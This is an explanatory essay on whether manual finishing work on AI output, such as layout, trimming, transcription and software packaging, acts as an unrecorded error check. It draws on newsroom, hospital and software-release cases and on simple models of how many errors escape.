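# Human finishing steps as unrecognized checks in AI pipelines

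## What finishing steps are and how they can act as checks

A finishing step is manual work on an AI system's output before anyone uses it, such as laying out pages, tidying a spreadsheet, cutting a draft to length or packaging a program for release. It comes near the end of a pipeline, which is the sequence of steps from a request to a published, released or used product, with an AI system doing at least one of them. The people who do finishing steps mostly have instructions about form, but while working on a text or file they may also notice errors in it and correct them. Researchers have no common name for this kind of checking, and what they know about it is scattered across publishing, software, design, data engineering and hospital records.

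### From a reporter's notes to a published story

*A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (Oremus and Nover, 2026) describes the AI rewrite desk at The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper. A reporter sends typed notes and quotes to a rewrite editor, who prompts a chatbot to turn them into a full draft. The editor reviews the draft and returns it to the reporter, who reads it a final time before publication. One story produced this way, about the possible repossession of 41 county sheriff's cruisers, was 600 words long.

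Both readings of the draft are designed checks, meaning steps whose stated purpose is to find errors and for which someone or something is responsible. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, acknowledges in CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) that the AI makes things up. She says it most often gets quotes wrong, but that no such error has reached publication. One of the newspaper's current or former journalists told Oremus and Nover anonymously that the AI stories run with minimal guardrails. The editor, Chris Quinn, disputes this, and neither side gave a count of errors.

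Software can also do the checking. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one attempt in six across all the newsrooms using the system (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). A sign-off is a stricter arrangement that requires a named person to record approval before the work can proceed.

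At most newspapers, people with other jobs also handle each story. Suppose a proofreader who is checking spelling and punctuation reads that a county has 410 sheriff's cruisers and asks whether the number should be 41. This is an incidental check, in which someone catches an error while assigned to do something else. Quinn has suggested that AI could take over proofreading and copyediting. One staff member objected out of concern for jobs rather than errors, saying that this "busy work" used to be someone's job.

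Some outlets leave very little opportunity for that kind of catch. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that RuntimeWire, an American site whose newsroom consists of AI agents, turned a conference transcript into a published story in about six minutes.

### The same work in other trades

In print publishing, the finishing steps are layout and proofs. An editor with more than ten years in the job, interviewed for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), makes sure that print files have the right format, accurate colors and no typos. Finding typos is therefore part of the assignment, while catching a wrong name in a caption would be incidental. Cutting text to fit works in a similar way. A worker in *Context Collapse* (2026), an interview study of AI at work, gets eight sentences per story from the AI and trims them to the two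 or three that go into a newsletter, which is hard to do without reading all eight.

In software, the finishing steps are packaging and release. A developer gathers the files, sets the version number, installs the program on a clean machine and writes notes on what has changed. Nobody has had to explain the changes before she writes the notes, and a change she cannot explain may well be a mistake.

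Designers prepare production files and hand them to the developers who will build the page. Often they begin with repairs. Lisa Carstens, a Spain-based designer, is busier than ever fixing logos that clients tried to make with AI, according to the San Antonio Observer's *The Rise of “AI Cleanup” Work*. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 16 tasks to 48 freelancers and to four AI agent systems of that year. Two thirds of the people who designed a company web page made it work on laptops, phones and tablets, although the instructions did not require it. The agents produced only laptop versions. A designer who shrinks a page to phone width finds out whether the headline still fits.

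The last manual step for data engineers is cleaning the data, which includes removing duplicates and making the dates uniform, and loading it into a database. In the same experiment, an agent that could not read scanned bills filled the spreadsheet with invented amounts. Today's agents are much better, but the case shows what cleaning can miss. The invented amounts were plausible errors, which look correct and can be found only with outside knowledge or a source. Loading fails if a column of numbers contains a letter, but a made-up $43.10 loads normally, so the engineer will catch it only by checking the bill.

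Wang and colleagues also suggest why working on something by hand might help a person check it. People who work by hand in ordinary applications see the result of each action as they go, which gives them "implicit, step-by-step verification", and they recheck less afterwards than people who produce the same output with a program. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) likewise says that people who typed their own documents understood every choice in them. But both describe people who made the whole thing, whereas a finisher handles part of it, late, and often for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, people rework AI text so that it sounds like them and they can claim it as their own.

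### The "last mile"

The AI industry calls this work the "last mile", a term from telephone networks and parcel delivery, where the final stretch to the customer is the awkward and expensive part. Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015) was an early use of the term for automation and discusses the people who do small online tasks that software cannot yet manage. Each time engineers automate one task, another appears that needs people, so the human work never runs out. Yet companies treat it as temporary and marginal, and it stays out of sight.

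Richard Tromans applied the phrase to generative AI in Artificial Lawyer's *Generative Legal AI + ‘The Last Human Mile’* (2022). He argued that a lawyer has to be there at the end because a contract may look right but be wrong. By 2026 vendors were using the phrase for the gap between a draft and a deliverable. MorphMind's *The Last Mile of AI* (2026) puts verification and correction in the final 20% of the work and says this part costs as much as it always did.

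In *Thoughts on AI and "The Last Human Mile"*, Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, replies to Tromans and argues that the metaphor is wrong because people who receive AI output don't just pick up where the machine left off. Unless they simply trust the result, they have to check it, which means going back over some or all of the work, and that takes the expertise the customer hoped to do without. Adams works for a company that sells a rival approach, but his point holds for checking. It holds less well for finishing, because someone who formats a contract does only the last part of the work. The question is how much of the earlier work that person can see while formatting.

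### Sight, knowledge and power

To stop an error, a person must see it, recognize it as an error, and be able to halt or fix the work. Philosophers and lawyers have drawn up similar lists for people who supervise AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires "causal power", the ability to change what happens, and "epistemic access", which covers both seeing an error and recognizing it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise say that a person must understand enough to recognize when to intervene and have enough control to do so.

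A finisher can have the page open and still miss a problem in it. The software company Atlassian gave people one of three versions of a proposal: unpolished, polished by AI, or polished and labeled as an early draft. Polish made reviewers 22% less likely to point out one flaw in the proposal and 15% less likely to notice another, according to Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*. Finishers often get text that is already polished, and they polish it further before the next person reads it.

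Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily where AI writes short versions of finished stories, best illustrates why the checker's knowledge matters. Its development editor told Trattner that a reporter who knows the story can check the short version in a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten short versions needs a fix. These are his estimates, since none of the newsrooms had measured these things. Trattner's explanation is that the reporter doing the check is the one person who already knows the right answer. A layout editor reading the same text could not tell that it misreported what someone said. People who know less about the material are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

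How much power people have at the finishing step depends on their job. The Lamp's *The Electronic Rewrite Man* reprints a letter to readers in which Quinn says that reporters in Cleveland "get the final say". A contractor who typesets the pages but may not change the wording can only send a query and hope someone answers before the deadline.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* adds two more conditions, self-control (which includes keeping one's attention on the task) and fitting intentions. Finishers are weakest on intentions, because they mean to complete the product rather than check it. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech quoted in Wilkins's *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), observes that people generally know when something they are making is done, but that it is much less obvious when to stop verifying. A finisher stops when the layout is done,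 however many errors remain. Some finishers spend very little time on the text. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured how long freelancers took between generating a cover letter with AI and sending it. Among the weaker writers, 68% took less than a minute on average, as did 51% of the stronger ones.

### Counting the errors that escape

An escaped error is one that is still present when someone uses the product. The catch rate of a step is the share of the errors reaching it that it removes. If a product starts with N errors and passes through steps with catch rates c₁, c₂ and so on, then

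escaped errors = N × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

provided that the steps are independent checks, which means that the misses of one are unrelated to the misses of the others.

In an invented example, a draft contains 100 errors, and a review catches 70% of them, leaving 30. A finishing step then catches 40% of those 30, leaving 18. Without the finishing step, 12 more errors would escape. Researchers have measured real catch rates best for machine-written hospital notes.

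If the two checks overlap completely instead of being independent, the 40 errors that the finisher would catch in the raw draft are all among the 70 that the review has already caught. The finisher then finds nothing, and 30 of the 100 errors remain with or without the finishing step.

Real cases probably fall in between, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the 100 errors are typos and half are wrong facts. The review catches 90% of the typos and 50% of the wrong facts, and the finisher catches 70% of the typos and 10% of the wrong facts. Their overall catch rates are still 70% and 40%, but the finisher now catches about 6 of the errors the review missed, instead of 12. About 24 errors escape, nearly all of them wrong facts. The value of the finishing step depends on whether the finisher notices different kinds of errors from the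 reviewer.

Software engineers have done this calculation for decades. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, starts with 5,000 defects and runs them through four rounds of testing that each catch between 35% and 42%. He also assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, so the fraction remaining after each round is 1 − 0.93c, where c is the fraction caught. Jones reports 613 defects in the delivered product, but he mostly subtracts the new defects from the running total when he should add them. The correct answer is about 835. The mistake is hard to notice without redoing the arithmetic. Finishers can also introduce errors, which the simple formula leaves out.

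### Why nobody counts the catches

Slides for a software quality course at the Rochester Institute of Technology give the usual way to estimate a step's catch rate, which is to divide the number of defects the step found by that number plus the number found later. A finisher who corrects a wrong date while adjusting the margins seldom records the correction, so there is no count from which to estimate that step's catch rate.

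The missing entry also distorts the figures for the other checkers. If users in the first example eventually report all 18 escaped errors, the records will show 70 errors found in review and 18 found later. The reviewer's catch rate will appear to be 70 out of 88, or about 80%, when it was really 70%, because the finisher's 12 catches are missing from the total. A manager who trusts the records and automates the finishing step will expect 18 errors to escape as before, but 30 will escape because nobody will catch the other 12.

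*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes this kind of silence among nurses, based on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of them chosen for excellent nursing. For 93% of the problems they met, the nurses did what was needed to continue the patient's care, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. Most of these problems were missing supplies, equipment or information, so the figure does not apply directly to errors in a document. But the observers also saw nurses correcting mistakes from the previous shift, such as a patient's diet that someone had entered wrongly in the computer. The nurses had decent reasons for working this way. They were short of time, they put the patient first, and seven of the nine who were asked found it gratifying to work around an obstacle.

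The time spent on finishing steps does get counted, but as a loss. Armand Feigenbaum, an expert on quality control, coined the term "hidden factory" for the unplanned fixes and workarounds that he saw at a General Electric plant in the early 1960s, which made up about 30% of all activity there. Walsh, in *How to find and fix hidden factories*, cites an MIT lecturer's view that software and office work contain far more hidden factories than manufacturing does. The usual advice is to find them and get rid of them. Surveys of AI at work treat this time in the same way. *Companies Are Leaving AI Gains on the Table* (2026), by Workday, a company that sells business software, reports that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is spent on fixing mistakes, rewriting and double-checking. It counts all of that time as a loss and does not separately count the errors that double-checking stopped.

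People disagree about finishing work in three ways. Some think it is a safeguard, and that an organization that automates it loses a check it didn't know it had. Others think manual finishing causes errors of its own and that software should do it. A third group thinks only a deliberate, recorded review counts as a check, and that a finisher who notices a problem does so by luck.

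## The view that finishing work is a safeguard

People who defend manual finishing say that it makes someone go through the product shortly before delivery. That person often has knowledge of the material that the AI system lacked, and tends to make different mistakes. No single work makes this whole case, which draws on safety research, the sociology of work, and studies of the people who typed and copied hospital records long before AI systems drafted them.

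### Workers who produce and protect

The safety argument comes from Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a treatise of 18 short points by a physician at the University of Chicago. Cook argues that hospitals, power plants and transport systems always contain flaws, and that disasters are rare because several small failures have to coincide. Designed safety features stop most failures early, and people at work stop most of the rest. These workers both make the product and prevent accidents, but outsiders usually notice only the production in quiet times and only the prevention after an accident.

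On this account, a manager who watches a production editor during a year with few serious errors will see only someone fixing margins. Cook also warns that organizations with low accident rates are tempted to adopt technology that removes small, frequent failures but can also lead to rare, serious ones that are hard to foresee. Formatting software would fit this pattern if it eliminated both crooked tables and the last reading in which somebody might have noticed a wrong dose.

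Cook offers an argument without measurements, and the workers he describes run live systems, where problems tend to become visible. But a finisher can let a wrong caption through and never hear about it. This difference matters to Cook's argument because he thinks people learn to recognize danger through close contact with failure.

### Work that leaves no trace

Sociologists can explain why a company might not know it had such a defense. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People judge work by indicators, such as "straining muscles, finished artifacts, a changed state of affairs". In one of the situations they analyze, according to the podcast Talking About Organizations, people can see the product of the work but not the worker. With finishing work, the product also doesn't show that someone caught an error,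 because a page with a corrected date looks exactly like one that had the right date from the start.

In *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the journal issue containing the article, Nardi (1998) says that reorganizations often eliminate valuable work of this kind because nobody recognizes that people are doing it, so the new plan allots no time or staff to it. One of her examples is the telephone operators at US West, a large American phone company, where managers had missed much of the skill in the job. Michael Muller found that the operators spent much effort helping callers whose requests for a number were muddled. A partly automated system had been planned around one standard call, and the design was poor. Muller and his colleagues redesigned it after studying what operators did, and the new version worked better for customers and operators and took less time per inquiry. So a job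 that looks routine can include repairing bad input, and a system designed without regard for that work can give poorer service and take longer. Nardi gives no figure for how many wrong numbers the operators prevented.

### What typists and clerks notice

Medical transcriptionists, whose main task is to turn doctors' recorded dictation into documents, are a closer match for finishers. In *Getting in Tune*, Schaeffer (2008) interviewed Gary David, a sociologist at Bentley College. Transcriptionists had told him that a person typing a dictation judges whether what the doctor said makes sense, while a person editing a draft made by speech recognition software judges whether the text matches the recording. If the doctor says the wrong dose and the software transcribes it faithfully, the editor can check the match perfectly and still pass the error.

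David had also heard that doctors often sign these documents without reading them closely, or at all. If so, the transcriptionist may be the last person to think about the content.

In David's *2007 Medical Transcription Survey*, 3,809 people estimated how many of the recordings they worked on contained various mistakes by the doctor. Only 18.5% said that none had a wrong drug or dose, while 72.7% put the share between 1% and 24%. David warns that these estimates are impressions and can't establish how common the errors were. They also leave out errors the transcriptionists didn't notice, so they can't show what share of errors was caught. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the common belief that transcriptionists "just type".

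These catches were only partly incidental. The trade's quality handbook counted it as a major error when a transcriptionist failed to flag a document, so people inside the trade knew flagging was part of the work. David reports that customers saw the work as closer to manual labor.

Two later studies support the view that transcription takes judgment. The 2009 article *Listening To What is Said* observed transcriptionists editing machine drafts and recommended against total automation. Interviews in *Understanding the Work of Medical Transcriptionists in the Production of Medical Records* identified several skills that speech recognition lacked at the time. Software has since improved enormously, which weakens the argument from missing skills. It weakens the argument about doctors' own mistakes less, because an accurate transcript still includes any dose the doctor misspoke. To catch that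 error, a person or another program has to question the content.

Radiology clerks copy doctors' orders for scans into the radiology department's computer system. *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information* (Mills, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes them as responsible for recognizing errors of content as well as grammar, but the project did not count the errors they caught. It measured how well the copies matched the orders at one Michigan health system. Some clerks had shortened "shoulder pain" to "pain", for example. About 60% of the copies matched fully before a short training session, and 81% did afterwards. This measure does not show whether clerks catch doctors' mistakes, because a clerk who copied every mistake could still get a perfect score.

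*Improving the Transcription of Patient Information From Image Requisitions* (DiRoberto, Lehto and Baccei, 2016) describes an earlier project of the same type. The technologists began adding information that they had obtained from patients and that the doctors had left off the orders. They did so only after receiving training and a new checklist, so access to the patients was apparently not enough.

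### Mistakes that people and models do not share

A finisher adds most by noticing what earlier checks missed, and defenders of finishing expect a person to do this better than a second AI model would. There is good evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often agree on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77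 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study by Zöller and colleagues in which physicians and language models diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. People and models also seem to look for different things. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that physicians reviewing 100 AI-drafted messages to patients flagged 54 problems of clinical reasoning and 16 of wording and readability, while an automated judge flagged 43 and 37 respectively.

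Amoei and colleagues nevertheless call the difference between clinicians and models "plausible rather than guaranteed". Some cases, such as certain breast lesions, are difficult for both radiologists and AI. The paper illustrates the problem with invented figures for 1,000 cases, in which the clinician errs in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). If an audit finds both wrong in 1.5%, the overlap is about twice what independence predicts, and the second reader catches correspondingly fewer of the first reader's errors.

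The difference also shrinks once one party has seen the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues report a trial in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. In another trial, physicians who received incorrect AI recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Amoei and colleagues propose having clinicians record a judgment before the model's answer appears.

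A finisher can't do that, because the draft is the thing to finish. This seems to me the weakest joint in the safeguard argument.

 Comparisons of people and models working separately will therefore tend to overstate what a finisher adds.

### Checking by the person who wrote the story

Already knowing the answer is the best protection against being led by a draft, and reporters at Bergens Tidende know it because they wrote the stories. The paper publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day. AI is not allowed to write them, but it writes a short version of each, which the reporter checks before an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, told Trattner that the reporter's check takes less time than writing a short version by hand. The editor's check adds a minute or two. At their slowest, the two checks together take about as long as writing the short version by hand, although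 an editor would probably check a handwritten version too.

Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, which works out at about two a day. Usually the grammar is clumsy, or the summary leaves out what the reporter considers the main point. He says invented facts turn up "almost never", and the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. The case therefore shows that a check can take little effort, but it is weak evidence of how well the check would stop serious errors, because there seem to be few to stop.

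These are estimates, and Trattner discloses ties to the newsrooms. Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, are partners in his research center and help fund it, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom, the third news organization he consulted.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She meant AI-generated content in general, while Vold meant summaries of a text the reporter had just finished. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that a knowledgeable checker may spot the remaining ones faster, but he says he can't separate the two effects. For contrast, he cites a BetterUp and Stanford survey in which 1,150 American employees were asked about AI work that looked finished and wasn't. They reported spending nearly two hours on each piece. The documents were longer than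 the summaries, and the times are self-reported. But office workers often have to check something they didn't make, and must first find out what a right answer would look like.

The checks in Bergen are designed, but incidental checks also take little time. A reporter who trims the summary of her own story to fit a phone screen will probably notice a wrong name without looking for it, because she knows the right one. Noticing it takes no extra time, so it can happen even when the schedule leaves none for checking.

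### Finishers who come to the text cold

Many finishers know much less than that reporter. Of the transcriptionists in David's survey, 58.9% typed for multiple doctors from multiple hospitals or practices, and 71.9% worked mainly from home. They had not been at the appointment. A good transcriptionist might question a dose that nobody prescribes, or notice that a left knee becomes a right knee two lines later. But medical knowledge won't help them catch the error if the doctor names a normal dose that this patient doesn't take.

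The clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* were in a better position because they were correcting notes of their own appointments. In some notes the software had assigned a spouse's transplant status to the patient. Transplants are ordinary entries in medical records, so only someone who had been in the room, or who checked the recording or the patient's chart, would notice the mistake. Even someone who was there has to remember what was said until they can correct the note. One physician in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* had corrections in mind after a visit and wondered whether they would still remember them at the end of the day.

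Finishers who suspect an error can ask about it, but they may not learn much from asking. In David's survey, 20.6% of respondents said they were never told how a flagged problem was resolved, and another 28.8% said they rarely were. Without an answer, they can't find out which of their suspicions were right. Experienced transcriptionists also told David's team that newer colleagues were more likely to trust the software over their own judgment.

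Even with this objection, a finishing step can be a useful check, but how useful depends heavily on who does it. Finishers who made the original, or who were present at the events it covers, can catch plausible errors with little effort. Those with general knowledge of the field can catch errors that clash with that knowledge or with the rest of the text. Someone with neither can catch typos and obvious nonsense, and software can do much of that. A newspaper that moves the trimming of summaries from its reporters to an outside contractor may therefore lose most of the check, even though a person still does the work by hand.

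## The view that manual finishing causes errors and should be automated

A finisher who can correct a product just before delivery can also damage it, and few later checks remain to catch the damage. Many software engineers therefore want to automate the finishing. People do a manual step a little differently each time, forget parts of it when tired or hurried, and often leave no record of what they did. A script does the same thing on every run, and engineers can test it beforehand.

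### The argument from continuous delivery

*Continuous Delivery* (Humble and Farley, 2010) is the classic statement of this view. The book is about deployment, which means installing a new version of a program on the computers that will run it. It lists deploying by hand as an "antipattern", a widespread but harmful habit. In the foreword, the programmer Martin Fowler calls the stretch between finished code and working product the "last mile".

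Humble and Farley's alternative begins when a programmer submits a change. Software turns the new code into a runnable program, tests it quickly and stores it. Slower tests then check whether the program does what the customer asked for. If it passes, people can press a button to install that same stored program on test machines, and then on the machines that serve customers. Many companies instead rebuild the program from the code at each stage, which can introduce a different version of a tool or component. Humble and Farley have seen bugs caused by this reach customers.

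Their most persuasive point is about practice. Teams install software on their own computers and on test machines all the time, but much less often on the machines customers depend on, so teams that work by hand get the least practice at the installation that matters most. If one script does all the installations, it has already run hundreds of times before an important release. If something goes wrong, the team can rule out the script and look at the settings or the machines. A person also improves with practice, but a hundred correct installations by hand don't guarantee that she will remember every step of the next one.

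Humble and Farley want to keep people in the process. Software repeats the routine tests, so testers have more time to explore the program, judge how easy it is to use and look at it on different devices. In a passage that *Automate Deployment* quotes, *Continuous Delivery* also leaves a person two tasks in a deployment: choosing the version and its destination, and pressing the button.

Later writers are blunter. AWS's *Anti-patterns for continuous delivery*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that manual deployments are inconsistent and invite human error. *Continuous Deployment* calls any human task or decision a bottleneck and describes typing and thinking as "vastly more error-prone" than running code. That comparison is fair for typing but less so for thinking, because a script can deal only with problems its writer foresaw.

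Minick, who had spent ten years helping companies automate their releases, complains in a set of slides that manual deployments are slow and inconsistent, and that nobody knows who deployed what. But he also lists the reasons people give for liking manual deployments, including that they see the output of each command they run. Wang and colleagues described the same step-by-step checking in people who work by hand.

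### The Claude Code release

In March 2026, Anthropic made an error of the kind these writers warn about when it released a new version of Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software. By then Boris Cherny, who created and leads the product, was leaving his own programming to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, reported in June that Cherny had written no code by hand for eight months. But releasing the product still involved manual work.

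Companies that want to keep their code private usually run it through a tool that makes it very hard for people to read. A source map is a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original, so anyone who has the map can rebuild the source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code on March 30 with its source map included. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the map and made the code public, exposing over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic quickly removed the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

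ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* takes its title from Cherny's explanation on X. He added that such mistakes are never one person's fault and come from the process, the culture or the infrastructure. He wrote that his team had already improved the automation and had more improvements on the way. Anthropic told ITPro that human error in packaging caused the release, and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

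This is strong evidence for automating. The error arose in packaging, and ordinary tests of the program would probably have missed it because an extra file doesn't stop a program from running. The manual step also gave someone a chance to notice the file, but nobody stopped the release.

Cherny did not say what the step was, or whether someone did it wrongly or forgot it. This omission matters because a script that packages everything in a folder will include the source map in every release until someone excludes it. To prevent the leak, someone had to write a rule that left the file out or a test that stopped the release if the file was there. Such a test is a designed check, and it is much easier to write than a test for a false sentence in the release notes, because software can recognize a source map by its name or contents.

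### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost far more in 2012. Its trading system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange would start on August 1. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review.

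The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused Power Peg's old switch, so on August 1 that switch started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest Power Peg. The server now kept sending orders after the customers had all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

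A script that works through a list of eight servers will not skip the last one. If the list is incomplete, the script will miss the same server every time, but a second script can compare the code on all the machines. The SEC recommended a simpler fix, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check", which it found could have revealed the missed server. It did not ask Knight to remove people from deployment.

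The technician's slip was also only one of several failures. Before the market opened, Knight's computers automatically sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, nobody was responsible for reading them, and employees generally did not. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the system by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

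Both sides can draw on the SEC's case against Knight. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it and gave no automatic warnings, and no automatic limit stopped the orders when the company's total exposure grew too large. But the SEC also warned that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

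### The GPT-5 launch charts

Design work can introduce errors as well. OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, with bar charts comparing it to earlier models. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that a bar labeled 69.1% was as tall as one labeled 30.8%, while a bar labeled 52.8% was taller than both. In a chart about deception by the models, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

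Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the numbers were accurate but that the company had "screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him as adding that another slide had wrong numbers. He blamed human error by very tired people working late. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, he also said the blog post and the technical document published with the model were accurate. But Tech.co reports that OpenAI later corrected the blog post, so it is unclear whether the errors were only in the slides.

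If Altman is right, the bars went wrong while the slides were being produced, after OpenAI had measured the results. Tech.co notes that his word is the only evidence for this. FlowingData observes that OpenAI had not said whether it made the charts with ChatGPT, and if it did, the people finishing the slides failed to catch an AI error rather than making one. Either way, the case counts against the safeguard view, because the error reached the broadcast even though anyone could have seen it by comparing the bars with their labels.

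Ordinary charting software would have prevented the mismatched bars, because it calculates each bar's height from its number. It would not have helped with the slide that had wrong numbers. If someone types 96.1 instead of 69.1, the software draws a tall, tidy bar that matches the label, so the error looks plausible.

### Errors added and errors caught

All three cases show errors that people may have added or let through during finishing. To decide whether to automate a step, a company also needs to know how many errors people catch while doing it.

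Take the earlier invented example, in which 30 errors reach a finisher, who catches 40% of them, or 12. Suppose the finisher also makes 5 new errors. The product then leaves with 23. A script that catches nothing and adds 1 error leaves 31, so the company is better off with the finisher, despite the new errors. In general, if N errors reach the step, c is the finisher's catch rate, and the finisher adds a errors while the script adds s, the finisher leaves fewer errors when

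c × N > a − s

With the figures above, the two sides are equal when N is 10, and the script does better if fewer than 10 errors reach the step. The case for automation therefore gets stronger as AI systems make fewer mistakes, because the finisher has less to catch but a tired person can still leave out a file or draw a bar at the wrong height.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a company would have to weight each one by the harm it does. A finisher who corrects a dozen typos in every release but exposes the source code once a year may do more harm than good. Catching a single wrong dose, on the other hand, may outweigh leaving a great many tables crooked.

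The catch rate also depends on what the step lets a person see. Someone who copies files from one server to another sees almost nothing of their contents, so they can easily make mistakes but are unlikely to catch any. The continuous delivery argument is very strong for work like this. It is weaker for trimming a news summary, which a person can hardly do without reading it. Retyping a newspaper story, as typesetters once did, falls in between, because it introduces typos but requires the typist to look at every word.

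Even people whose job is to watch for problems may catch few of them. Slack's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* describes how the workplace messaging company used to appoint developers as "Deploy Commanders" for two-hour shifts. They guided new versions through the release, watched screens of measurements and ran tests by hand. But hundreds of developers shared the job, so each might do it only every few months. They had the authority to act, but their most common feedback to the release team was that they didn't feel confident making decisions because they didn't know what normal looked like. Slack now has an automated system that releases new versions around the clock.

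Slack's experience does not mean that every company should remove the last manual step. Redgate, which sells database management software, points out that in Google's 2019 survey of software teams, only 69% of the best performers, who released often and had few failures, said they had fully automated the final deployment. These teams had invested heavily in automated checks of the code. The survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show that the remaining manual steps helped, but it does suggest that a team can release safely without automating everything if it tests thoroughly first.

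Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes a later program to reduce harm from releases. The program's goals likewise included faster repairs by people as well as by software. Slack also wanted to detect problems earlier and limit their spread.

### What incident reports leave out

Much of the evidence for automation comes from incident reports, which people write after something has gone wrong. An engineer at Heroku, which hosts other companies' web applications, wrote one about a release that required two manual steps. One step, updating the settings, was needed only occasionally. The solution was to merge the steps so that nobody had to remember the extra one. As an alternative, the engineer proposed a warning that appears when the settings and the code don't match, and wrote that computers "don't make mistakes".

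The reasoning is sensible, but if someone had updated the settings by hand, noticed a wrong value and corrected it, the release would have gone well and there would have been nothing to report. A company that reads only its incident reports will therefore learn about the times a manual step caused trouble, but very few of the times it prevented it. No study seems to have measured the size of this bias for finishing steps. The bias follows from people writing reports mostly when something goes wrong, and it fits with the nurses who fixed nearly all their problems without telling anyone.

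Automated checks have an advantage here because a failed test usually leaves a log entry, while a finisher's catch seldom does. In the invented example, automating the step would reduce the errors it adds from 5 to 1. A manager could reasonably report an 80% improvement, even though total escaped errors would rise from 23 to 31.

The records also omit some of the harm that finishers do. People make some mistakes that they correct a minute later and others that no customer ever reports. Manual work therefore probably causes more errors than incident reports suggest, and a full count might favor automation even more strongly. But an organization can't find that out from its failures alone. The public accounts of the Knight and Claude Code cases leave out how many bad releases the same people had stopped before.

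Investigating failures one at a time can also lead to narrow repairs. In October 2011, Knight's staff left test data in a trading system after a weekend drill, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by adding limits to that system and an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not asked whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and Knight's much larger loss followed ten months later.

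*Continuous Delivery* shows how a manual step can be blamed for an error that it exposed. Humble and Farley worked on a project where about 80 developers ran automated tests on every change, covering around 90% of the code. When specialists installed the latest version on a test machine by hand, it did not work. The team spent a long time looking for a mistake in the installation, since manual installations often went wrong. Then a senior developer found that the program didn't run on his own computer either. A small bug had kept it from starting for three weeks, and nobody had noticed because the developers usually ran the tests without opening the program.

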